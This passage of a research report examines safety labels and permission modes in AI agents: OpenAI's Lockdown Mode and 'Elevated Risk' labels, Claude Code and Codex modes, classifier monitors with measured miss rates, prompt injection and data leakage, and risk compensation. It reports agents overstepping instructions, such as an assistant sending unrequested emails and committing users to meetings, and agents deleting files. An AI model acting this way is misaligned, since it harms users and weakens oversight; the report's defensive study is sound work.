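| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
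| Deep research (long automated searches) | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Cannot use the network |
| Files | ChatGPT cannot download them for analysis, but can use those the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in an organisation's workspace | The administrator decides |

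Fixed rules enforce most of these limits. OpenAI turned some features off completely because it could not give "strong deterministic guarantees" that data would be safe while they were running. Lockdown Mode therefore protects people partly by stopping ChatGPT from working as an agent. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so programmers who turn it on in ChatGPT get no extra protection in Codex.

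While the mode is on, the label "LOCKDOWN MODE" appears in the web version's text box, and the user can click it to turn the mode off for that chat. The label accurately reports the setting, but "lockdown" ordinarily means keeping intruders out, and this mode mainly stops data from leaving. The help page warns that hostile instructions can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. It also says the mode isn't guaranteed to prevent data theft, which remains possible through connected apps or new techniques.

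Users might also mistake the mode for a privacy setting, much as people expect too much of private browsing. The mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or whether OpenAI may use their conversations to improve its models.

In an organisation's workspace, the name "Lockdown Mode" can cover very different levels of protection. OpenAI advises administrators against giving people in this mode untrusted apps, and against letting even trusted apps make changes that an attacker might be able to see. If an administrator ignores this advice, staff still see the same reassuring name, but their data can leak more easily.

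OpenAI said in a February post that most users did not need the mode, and in June its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at elevated risk because of who they are or what they work on. Willison (2026) concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined data thief. The February post supports this reading, since OpenAI wrote there that the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address some risks of connecting AI products to the web.

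Fixed rules also depend on the software around them. In November 2026 TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that OpenAI had patched a flaw researchers had found in Lockdown Mode. The label would have looked the same before and after the patch.

### "Elevated Risk" labels

The negative indicator is an orange shield containing an exclamation mark, with the words "Elevated Risk". OpenAI puts it on what it calls a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, its web browser. The features mostly involve network access, and prompt injection is the most common risk. Neither the launch post nor OpenAI's help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, gives the full list, but both give the example of the setting that lets Codex use the internet, for instance to look up documentation.

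On that settings screen, the label comes with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when internet access is appropriate. Developers see it beside the setting it describes, while they are deciding whether to turn on access. Chrome's "Not secure" label could not do this for most visitors. But a developer who turned on internet access months ago may have no reason to open the screen again.

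The label doesn't restrict anything or change the feature's protections, and the user decides whether to turn the feature on. The label also has a legal meaning that few people would guess from the icon, because OpenAI offers labeled features on an "early access basis", outside the usual warranties for its services.

OpenAI's shield is an odd choice for a warning, because shields and padlocks did best as signs of security in icon tests Google published in 2016. The orange colour and exclamation mark presumably change how people read it, but OpenAI has not published a test of the icon.

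OpenAI wrote in February that it would remove the label from a feature once it determined that security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". On its help page, it says only that it "may" remove the label once the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither statement gives a measurable standard, whereas the Chrome team had proposed percentages of encrypted browsing at which it might change its labels. When an "Elevated Risk" label disappears, users will have to trust OpenAI that the danger has fallen, and they may reasonably assume that a feature that never had the label is safe. Yet OpenAI acknowledges on its Lockdown Mode page that even an uploaded file can carry a prompt injection.

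### Mode names in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a programmer's computer, and most have several modes that determine when they stop to ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, displays the current mode in a status bar. The table summarises Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Label on the screen | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|
| "manual mode on" | Reads files |
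| "accept edits on" | Also edits files and runs common file commands |
| "plan mode on" | Reads files and, where auto mode is available, runs commands that a second model approves |
| "auto mode on" | Everything, with background safety checks |
| "don't ask on" | Only what the user approved in advance |
| "bypass permissions on" | Nearly everything |

Some of these names could mislead. "Don't ask" is among the strictest modes, though it sounds reckless, and Anthropic suggests it for locked-down automated jobs. Anthropic lists deleting files in the working folder among the commands that "accept edits" allows, though the name suggests only changes to text. The status bar puts a pause symbol beside manual and plan modes and a double arrow beside the other four. Users can tell from the symbols roughly whether the agent will stop and wait for them, but not how well they are protected when it doesn't.

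The label "plan mode" can describe two kinds of protection. The mode tells Claude to propose changes without making them, and the software normally also blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In a terminal session where the user has made bypass mode available, the software doesn't block edits, so the protection may depend only on Claude following the instruction.

Other names make the danger explicit. A programmer can start Claude Code without permission checks by typing a command that includes "dangerously-skip-permissions". Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a mode called YOLO, for "you only look once", which its *Core concepts* describes as "High risk, high speed". Codex has a setting called "danger-full-access", but the menu in the Codex app, pictured in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, says only "Full access". Many less technical users probably use the menu and so don't see the word "danger".

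The name "auto mode" suggests neither danger nor safety. In this mode a second model, called a classifier, checks most of the riskier actions before they run. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made the mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and later for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. It warns in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety". In the company's March tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. A user who knows only that the mode is the default could easily assume that it stops every dangerous action.

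OpenAI's name for a similar mode in Codex, "Auto-review", is more reassuring. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the mode with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a restricted area without review. The reviewing model examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Someone who took the name to mean that a model reviews every action would be wrong about 93 per cent of them. OpenAI describes the mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", though a user could also suppose that it gives Codex more access. Trębacz and colleagues say the mode should not be treated as a security guarantee.

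### Sandboxes, logged-out agents and verified connectors

The restricted area in Codex is a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on every command the agent runs. By default, Codex can edit files only in chosen folders and has no network access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends such limits because they make agents much easier to oversee. The operating system enforces the literal guarantee, but a user who hears "sandbox" may think nothing valuable is at risk inside it. The agent can still damage her project and read files elsewhere on the computer. OpenAI suggests an additional rule for people who want to stop it from reading passwords and similar secrets.

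Codex applies its sandbox automatically under "Default permissions", with no special badge, and shows a warning at startup if a required component is missing on Linux. This is close to the secure default that Chrome's developers wanted for the web.

AI browsers raise a different problem because the agent can use websites where its user is already logged in. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it began the prompt for agent mode by reassuring users that "ChatGPT is built to protect you", according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). OpenAI then warned that attackers might still access users' data or act in their name. It also let users choose, for each site, whether the agent was logged in.

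If the agent isn't logged in to the user's bank, it cannot make a payment from her account, because the bank gives it no more access than any other visitor. This protection does not depend on a model's judgement. But "logged out" could suggest anonymity, even though the agent still has whatever the user told it when she set the task. It can also encounter hostile instructions on the pages it reads.

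"Verified" marks on connectors have the weakest basis. A connector links an agent to an outside service such as email or a calendar, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The maker of each connector writes the names and descriptions of its tools, and Yan points out that no central authority checks whether they fully describe what the tools do. A "verified" mark therefore guarantees only what the company awarding it has chosen to check, perhaps just the maker's identity, but users may assume someone has tested the connector's behaviour. The unchecked company names in early website certificates left a similar gap.

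Even an accurate description can be hard to turn into a simple label. Yan asked a language model to classify what 100 tools could do, using only the information their makers supplied. The model agreed with human labellers about a tool's main action 90 per cent of the time, but matched their full set of labels only 69 per cent of the time. Yan had deliberately included difficult tools, so ordinary ones would probably give better results. The human labellers also relied on the descriptions without running the tools, so neither they nor the model could have caught a false description.

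### How people respond to permission prompts

Users approve nearly all of the permission prompts that AI agents show them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they do not accept everything an agent shows them.

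Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. OpenAI's reviewing model examines every request and also approves about 99 per cent of them. How people respond to dangerous commands is better evidence.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the habituation researchers have found with browser warnings.

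Anthropic published these results to justify a new default. The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own computers, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk. In the 2007 bank experiment, people using their own accounts were more careful than those playing a role. Boredom with a paid task may also explain some of the decline. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6 per cent is low.

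People also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowing every command that began with the word "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might write. Names that state the danger have evidently failed to deter many people, but these figures don't show how many more would have used a mode with a milder name.

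*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not made the consequences clear; some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a long script, and the user approves it without knowing what the script will delete. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often allowing actions without prompts leads to harm.

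Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) tended to trust agents more in areas they knew less well, where they were least able to check the work. One released a feature after reading every line of it, though it was written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works", the developer said. Another felt more confident when two different agents agreed.

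Yan's experiment produced a more hopeful result for human review. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a model reviewed the actions for the second group, and the third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

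People who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, judging from Yan's counts. People who decided on every action blocked 20 percentage points more (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32), and the model blocked 14.5 points more (3 to 26). The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

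People who wrote rules may have felt protected and so been less careful, an effect called risk compensation. But Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways and did not test this explanation.

Human review did far better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's experiment, and at least as well as the automated reviewer. The studies used different reviewing models, but the difference in tasks probably matters too. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were excessive, so participants were often reminded to be careful. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent.

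### Experiments on labels and trust

No published experiment appears to have compared what people let the same AI agent do with and without a safety badge. Even research on permission prompts is new. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) says no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents as they arise.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is the nearest recent test of negative labels, though it used a chatbot. Researchers divided 2,610 people among four versions of a system that tended to flatter its users: one with no label, one labelled only as AI, one with a label disclosing the flattery, and one with a label that also described its possible impact. The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels reduced people's trust in the system's morals by 0.16 to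 0.18 standard deviations. They reduced trust in its performance by 0.11, less than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The labels had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews the closest evidence on positive labels, which concerns certificates on automated investment advisers and online shops. Some experiments found that such labels had no effect on trust, possibly because participants did not understand them. Others found that seals on shopping sites increased trust and eased people's worries. In survey data from 2020, about 71 per cent of investors who had used an automated adviser called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. What investors say they value may not predict how they would treat an agent with a badge.

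## How far the browser precedent applies to AI agents

With no experiment on agent safety badges to go by, the case against them rests on an argument from browsers:

1. People take a reassuring badge to mean more than it does.
2. People seldom notice when a badge is missing.
3. Most cases are protected, and software can tell which ones are not.
4. Designers should therefore leave protection unmarked and mark the exceptions.

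Most of the evidence that people misread security badges comes from the padlock, while most of the evidence that they overlook missing badges comes from the extended-validation badge. Google could count encrypted pages through its browser, so it knew by 2018 that most web pages were encrypted, but developers of agents have no comparable count.

### What users would think a badge covers

An agent's safeguard often covers some actions but not others that look similar to the user. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested assistants on everyday tasks that gave them opportunities to overstep. One of them, Fo, has guardrails that hold certain emails until the user approves them. With the guardrails on, Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails as without them, including one to a landlord the user had only been complaining about. The guardrails stopped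 these emails before they were sent. But no guardrail covered accepting a meeting on an email thread the user had handed over, and Fo committed the user to the meeting just as readily as it did without guardrails. A "protected" badge on Fo would accurately describe its handling of these emails but would mislead users who assumed it also covered accepting meetings.

Users are unlikely to discover such gaps by checking. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 97.0 per cent of users trusted agents to perform tasks correctly and 75.9 per cent said they checked the work, but the checks were often superficial. One user looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the AI with the logic. People interviewed for *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) liked the idea of an agent that would guard their privacy across all their accounts, and some said it would give them "peace of mind". The researchers worried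 that such users would stop watching for problems themselves.

A badge might even make people careless about dangers they know it doesn't cover. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks where a helmet could not protect them. A helmet is very different from a label on a screen, so this result is only a reason to test whether badges have a similar effect.

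Some users are already wary of agents. Of the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?*, 18 rated the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. People who start out suspicious may read less into a badge than web users read into the padlock, but they may also be the people a badge reassures most.

### Choosing a mode instead of spotting an impostor

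The evidence on missing badges applies less well to AI agents. A bank's customer had to notice that a fake site lacked the EV badge, and the fraudster relied on her missing this. An agent's user has usually chosen the mode herself, in a product she may use every day, and nobody gains by hiding the label from her. Connectors are the exception, because someone could publish a malicious one that imitates a well-known email service, and the user would then have to notice that it lacked a "verified" mark.

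Users who choose their own mode still need to know which one is on. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 43 per cent of people using Claude Code in a terminal had a standing rule such as one letting the agent run any command beginning with "python". Auto mode suspends such rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. If a programmer switches from auto to manual mode to be more careful, Python scripts could therefore run without a prompt or an automated check.

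Removing every sign of an agent's mode would take away information that affects what the user should do next, whereas the EV badge showed a company name that few people used. Removing Chrome's padlock did not raise this problem, since visitors do not choose whether a site is encrypted.

### Whether agents have a secure default

A browser can check whether each connection uses HTTPS, but whether an agent's action is safe often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The same command would be fine if the user had asked for it by name.

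The browser precedent applies best to fixed limits on an agent, such as a sandbox, because software can report whether they are on, as it can with HTTPS. Codex already applies its sandbox by default without a badge.

Chrome's team had proposed that 75 per cent encryption would justify warnings and 85 per cent would justify dropping the positive mark. In August 2026 at most three-quarters of interactive Claude Code sessions started with any permission checks in place, which by those thresholds would be about enough for warnings but too little to drop the positive mark. The share of sessions that were actually protected was lower, because many of the users with checks in place had the broad rules described above. That share has probably risen since Anthropic made auto mode the default later that month.

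Even with a high share, warnings would work differently for agents. Browsers showed "Not secure" because a site owner had failed to secure the site, whereas a "Full access" warning would describe a setting the agent's user chose herself. She already knows about it, and changing it would take away the convenience she wanted. The warning may still help someone who shares the computer, inherits the settings or has forgotten about them.

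Showing only warnings would also encourage people to assume that any action without one is safe, as readers did with unlabelled headlines. They would sometimes be wrong if the classifier missed some dangerous actions.

### When a safeguard makes people less careful

Agent users can also respond to a safeguard by checking less or delegating more, which would be a form of risk compensation. In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, Hedlund described risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions.

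The effect on an agent's user can be written as a product:

surviving harm = amount delegated × share the safeguard misses × share the user then misses

As an illustration, suppose that an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and its user catches half of them by reviewing its work, so 50 get through. The developer then adds a safeguard that stops 30 per cent of harmful actions. If the user reviews the remaining 70 as carefully as before, 35 get through. But if she feels protected and catches only a fifth of them, 56 get through, which is more than before the safeguard was added.

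| Situation | Amount delegated | Safeguard misses | User misses | Surviving harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Safeguard, same care | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Safeguard, user catches only a fifth | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Safeguard, same care, 43% more delegated | 1.43 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Safeguard, user catches 40%, 20% more delegated | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

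If review stays the same, the gain vanishes once delegation grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If delegation stays the same, it vanishes once the user's catch rate falls from 50 to about 29 per cent. Two smaller changes together can also eliminate the gain, as the last row shows.

In the fourth row, more delegation lets the user get 43 per cent more work done for the same total harm, so each task is still 30 per cent safer. She may reasonably accept that trade-off for her own files, but her colleagues may not if the agent can also delete theirs.

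The example assumes that the safeguard catches subtle and obvious dangers equally well. If it stops only actions the user would have caught anyway, 50 dangerous actions still get through even when she stays just as careful. A user can also add little to a strong safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those.

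### Offsets that researchers have measured

Road safety has the longest record. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, related the actual change in safety to the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour:

actual change = (1 + *f*) × expected change

An *f* of zero means people's behaviour makes no difference, and −1 means their behaviour cancels the benefit. Below −1, the measure increases harm. In the worked example, engineers would expect harm to fall by 30 per cent, but it rises by 12 per cent when the user catches only a fifth, so *f* is −1.4.

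Real safeguards vary widely in how much of their benefit people offset by taking less care. Evans's estimate for seat-belt laws was between −0.1 and 0.2, which is close to no offset. Anti-lock brakes did not change the total number of crashes in a trial that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers cars with or without them. Drivers with anti-lock brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice, although the crashes this caused were milder than the ones the brakes prevented.

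Painted pedestrian crossings are Evans's closest case to a security badge, because paint marks a place as safe without physically protecting anyone. In a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings, people who crossed at the painted ones were about twice as likely to be hit by a car. Evans thought the paint had given pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. However, the painted crossings were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the unpainted ones in other ways.

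Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, reviewed explanations for why people take more risks in response to some safety measures than others. According to Hedlund, people compensate in this way when they notice a measure, it affects them, they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they are free to change it. An agent's safety badge makes the safeguard noticeable, and users can get more done by delegating more, which they are free to do. Drivers also seem to compensate more for brakes, which help avoid accidents, than for airbags, which reduce injuries when accidents happen. If the same is true of people using agents, a visible safeguard that blocks harmful actions would lead them to take more risks than a good backup would.

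When people feel safer and take more risks, some of the resulting harm can fall on others. The Flemish review cites a British study in which casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent after the 1983 seat-belt law, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. The study did not rule out other causes.

Research on face masks found smaller effects. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than 4,500 street encounters in Paris in which experimenters asked pedestrians for directions. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. Even under extreme assumptions, this cancelled only part of the mask's protection. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans under mask orders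 spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home, but could not determine whether transmission rose or fell overall.

The nearest measurement for agents comes from an experiment on permission rules by Yan (a different Yan). People who had written rules in advance approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on every action. Their "never" rules blocked about 13 per cent of excessive actions, but 60 per cent still went through, compared with the roughly 35 per cent that would have done so if they had been as careful with the rest as the other group.

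This matches the pattern in the worked example, but the cause is uncertain. The rule-writers saw prompts only where their own rules required them, and Yan treated the comparison of approval rates as exploratory. The rule-writers also reported no more control than the other groups, which is weak evidence against the idea that writing rules made them complacent.

The results from Yan's automated-review group are more reassuring. A model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. Participants approved 46.1 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3 per cent among people without a model's help, a small difference that chance could explain. Knowing that a model had screened the actions did not make people dramatically less careful, at least over a session of about ten minutes.

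People may check AI agents' work less carefully the longer they use them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell during those months. The researchers could not measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

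Users also delegate more with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have replaced step-by-step approval with a different kind of supervision. Nobody yet knows whether people who grant more autonomy look more closely at the actions they review.

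A 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, cited in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), suggests how large the loss of attention could be. People with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while people without one missed 3 per cent. An aid with that effect would have to catch about 93 per cent of events for people using it to miss no more than people without it.

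Auto mode may meet a standard like that for most users, because they catch so few dangerous commands themselves. The paid testers let through 86 per cent of dangerous commands and the classifier 11 per cent, so delegation would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which is far below an eightfold increase. Pull requests are a rough measure of delegation, though, and the teams that adopted the mode may have been busier anyway.

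Real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. Someone who really would catch nine in ten dangerous commands has little to gain from switching to auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes.

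A strong safeguard can therefore survive a good deal of compensation. The greater danger is a weak one with a confident name.

### What an agent could display instead

The most direct remedy is to name the mechanism and its limits. A label such as "No internet access" or "Can edit this folder only" gives users less to misread than "Protected". In the private-browsing experiment, texts corrected some of the worst mistakes by stating plainly who could still watch the user. This approach works well for fixed limits, but a classifier is hard to describe in a few words. "Checks most risky actions and misses some" is accurate but doesn't much help someone decide whether to leave an agent running overnight. Precise terms can also fail the people who most need them, who may not realise that an agent with "no internet access" can still delete their photographs.

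Users are more supportive of warnings at the irreversible action. When the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* were asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews before actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. Well-placed checks can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. Their software estimated when a check would take less time than redoing work later, and paused the agent at those points. Tasks took 13.54 per cent less time than when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks. The method minimises time, so it would need to be changed to account for rare disasters.

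People may not apply this caution unprompted. The students said their trust depended on whether an action could be undone. But *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), which observed what people did, found that they used a chat assistant somewhat more for deleting things than for updating them. The difference was only descriptive, but it gives no sign that people use the assistant less when the stakes are higher.

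Warnings can fail because people approve the action anyway. In Yan's experiment, 35 per cent of the people who decided on every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. Even careful users can't judge a command if the prompt doesn't show its effect, which was true of some prompts in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The software must also recognise which actions are irreversible. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the system that classified tools missed 14 per cent of the actions it should have blocked.

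A developer can ask the agent, as well as the user, whether an action should go ahead. *SEAM* (2026) copied agents' runs just before a final click, let one copy continue, and asked the other whether to proceed. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and completed harmless tasks by less than 3 points. It helped most when the fact that made the action harmful was on the page in front of the agent, and it had almost no effect when the agent had read that fact several steps earlier. This check needs no attention from the user, but it does not prevent most of the failures.

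A panel one click away has room to explain which actions an agent's safeguard covers, what it has blocked and which rules are in force. Browsers have tried this, and hardly anyone opened the panel. More people might open an agent's panel if they go there to change permissions, but important warnings should not depend on people opening it.

The remaining option is to show no badge, which leaves users no badge to misread. If Hedlund is right that people compensate for safeguards they notice, an invisible one also keeps more of its benefit. But the safeguard would not be fully invisible, because users of auto mode notice that the prompts have stopped. People at high risk also need to confirm that a mode such as Lockdown Mode is on before they open a sensitive file, and the programmer with the Python rule needs to know when the classifier is off.

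A neutral mode name identifies the mode without implying that it is safe, much as Chrome's tune icon kept the padlock's button without its reassurance. It fits well with a plain warning when someone removes a fixed limit and with rare prompts before irreversible actions. None of these studies tested that combination, and people can come to read even a neutral name as "safe" once they get used to it.

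### An experiment modelled on Chrome's

A company that makes agents could settle much of this with the method Thompson and colleagues used for the EV badge. It would randomly hide the reassuring badge from some of the people already using a protected mode and leave the safeguard itself unchanged for everyone. The mode's plain name would stay in the settings so that anyone who needed it could find it.

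Random assignment matters because people who choose a protected mode differ from those who don't. *Delegating or Doing?* found that reliance on the assistant looked more like a stable personal habit than a response to the task. Evans describes a similar problem with anti-lock brakes. German insurers found higher crash rates in cars that had them, possibly because riskier drivers had bought those cars.

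| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Do people grant more permissions with the badge? | Share of prompts approved, new standing rules, switches to full access |
| Do they review less? | Time spent on each prompt, changes opened before approval, interruptions |
| Do they delegate more? | Number and length of tasks, access to new accounts or folders |
| Do they approve more irreversible actions? | Deletions, payments, messages sent and code published |
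| Does more harm get through? | Restored backups, reversed changes, user reports, graded samples of sessions |

If the groups behave alike, the badge probably has as little effect as the EV badge did, and removing it does no harm. If people without the badge review more and approve fewer dangerous actions, the badge has been offsetting some of the protection by making people less careful. People without it might also mistake which mode they are in more often, which would be a reason to keep some label. The company should analyse new users separately, because people used to the badge may react to the change itself for a week or two.

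Harm is the hardest outcome to measure because it is rare. About 5,300 prompts in each group would be enough to detect a fall in approvals from 97 to 96 per cent. But if one session in 10,000 ended in serious harm, detecting a one-fifth change in that rate would take roughly four million sessions in each group. Both figures assume the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and treat every prompt or session as independent. Since each person contributes many, the numbers needed would be higher. A company with too few sessions would have to rely on approvals and review time, which are useful only if they predict harm.

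Thompson and colleagues judged their experiment low-risk because hiding a reassuring sign should, at most, make people more cautious. The same reasoning applies to hiding an AI agent's "protected" badge, but not to hiding its "Full access" warning. A company running such a trial should leave that warning in place for everyone and be able to end the trial at once, as Chrome's developers could.

Both groups keep the safeguard, so the trial would measure only the risk compensation caused by the badge. Measuring how people respond to the safeguard itself would require removing it for some of them, and it would be unethical for a company to do that to customers whose real files are at stake. Researchers could instead test this with paid participants in a simulated workplace, split into four groups with the safeguard on or off and the badge shown or hidden. One group would see the badge without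 having the safeguard, much like pedestrians at a crossing marked only with paint.
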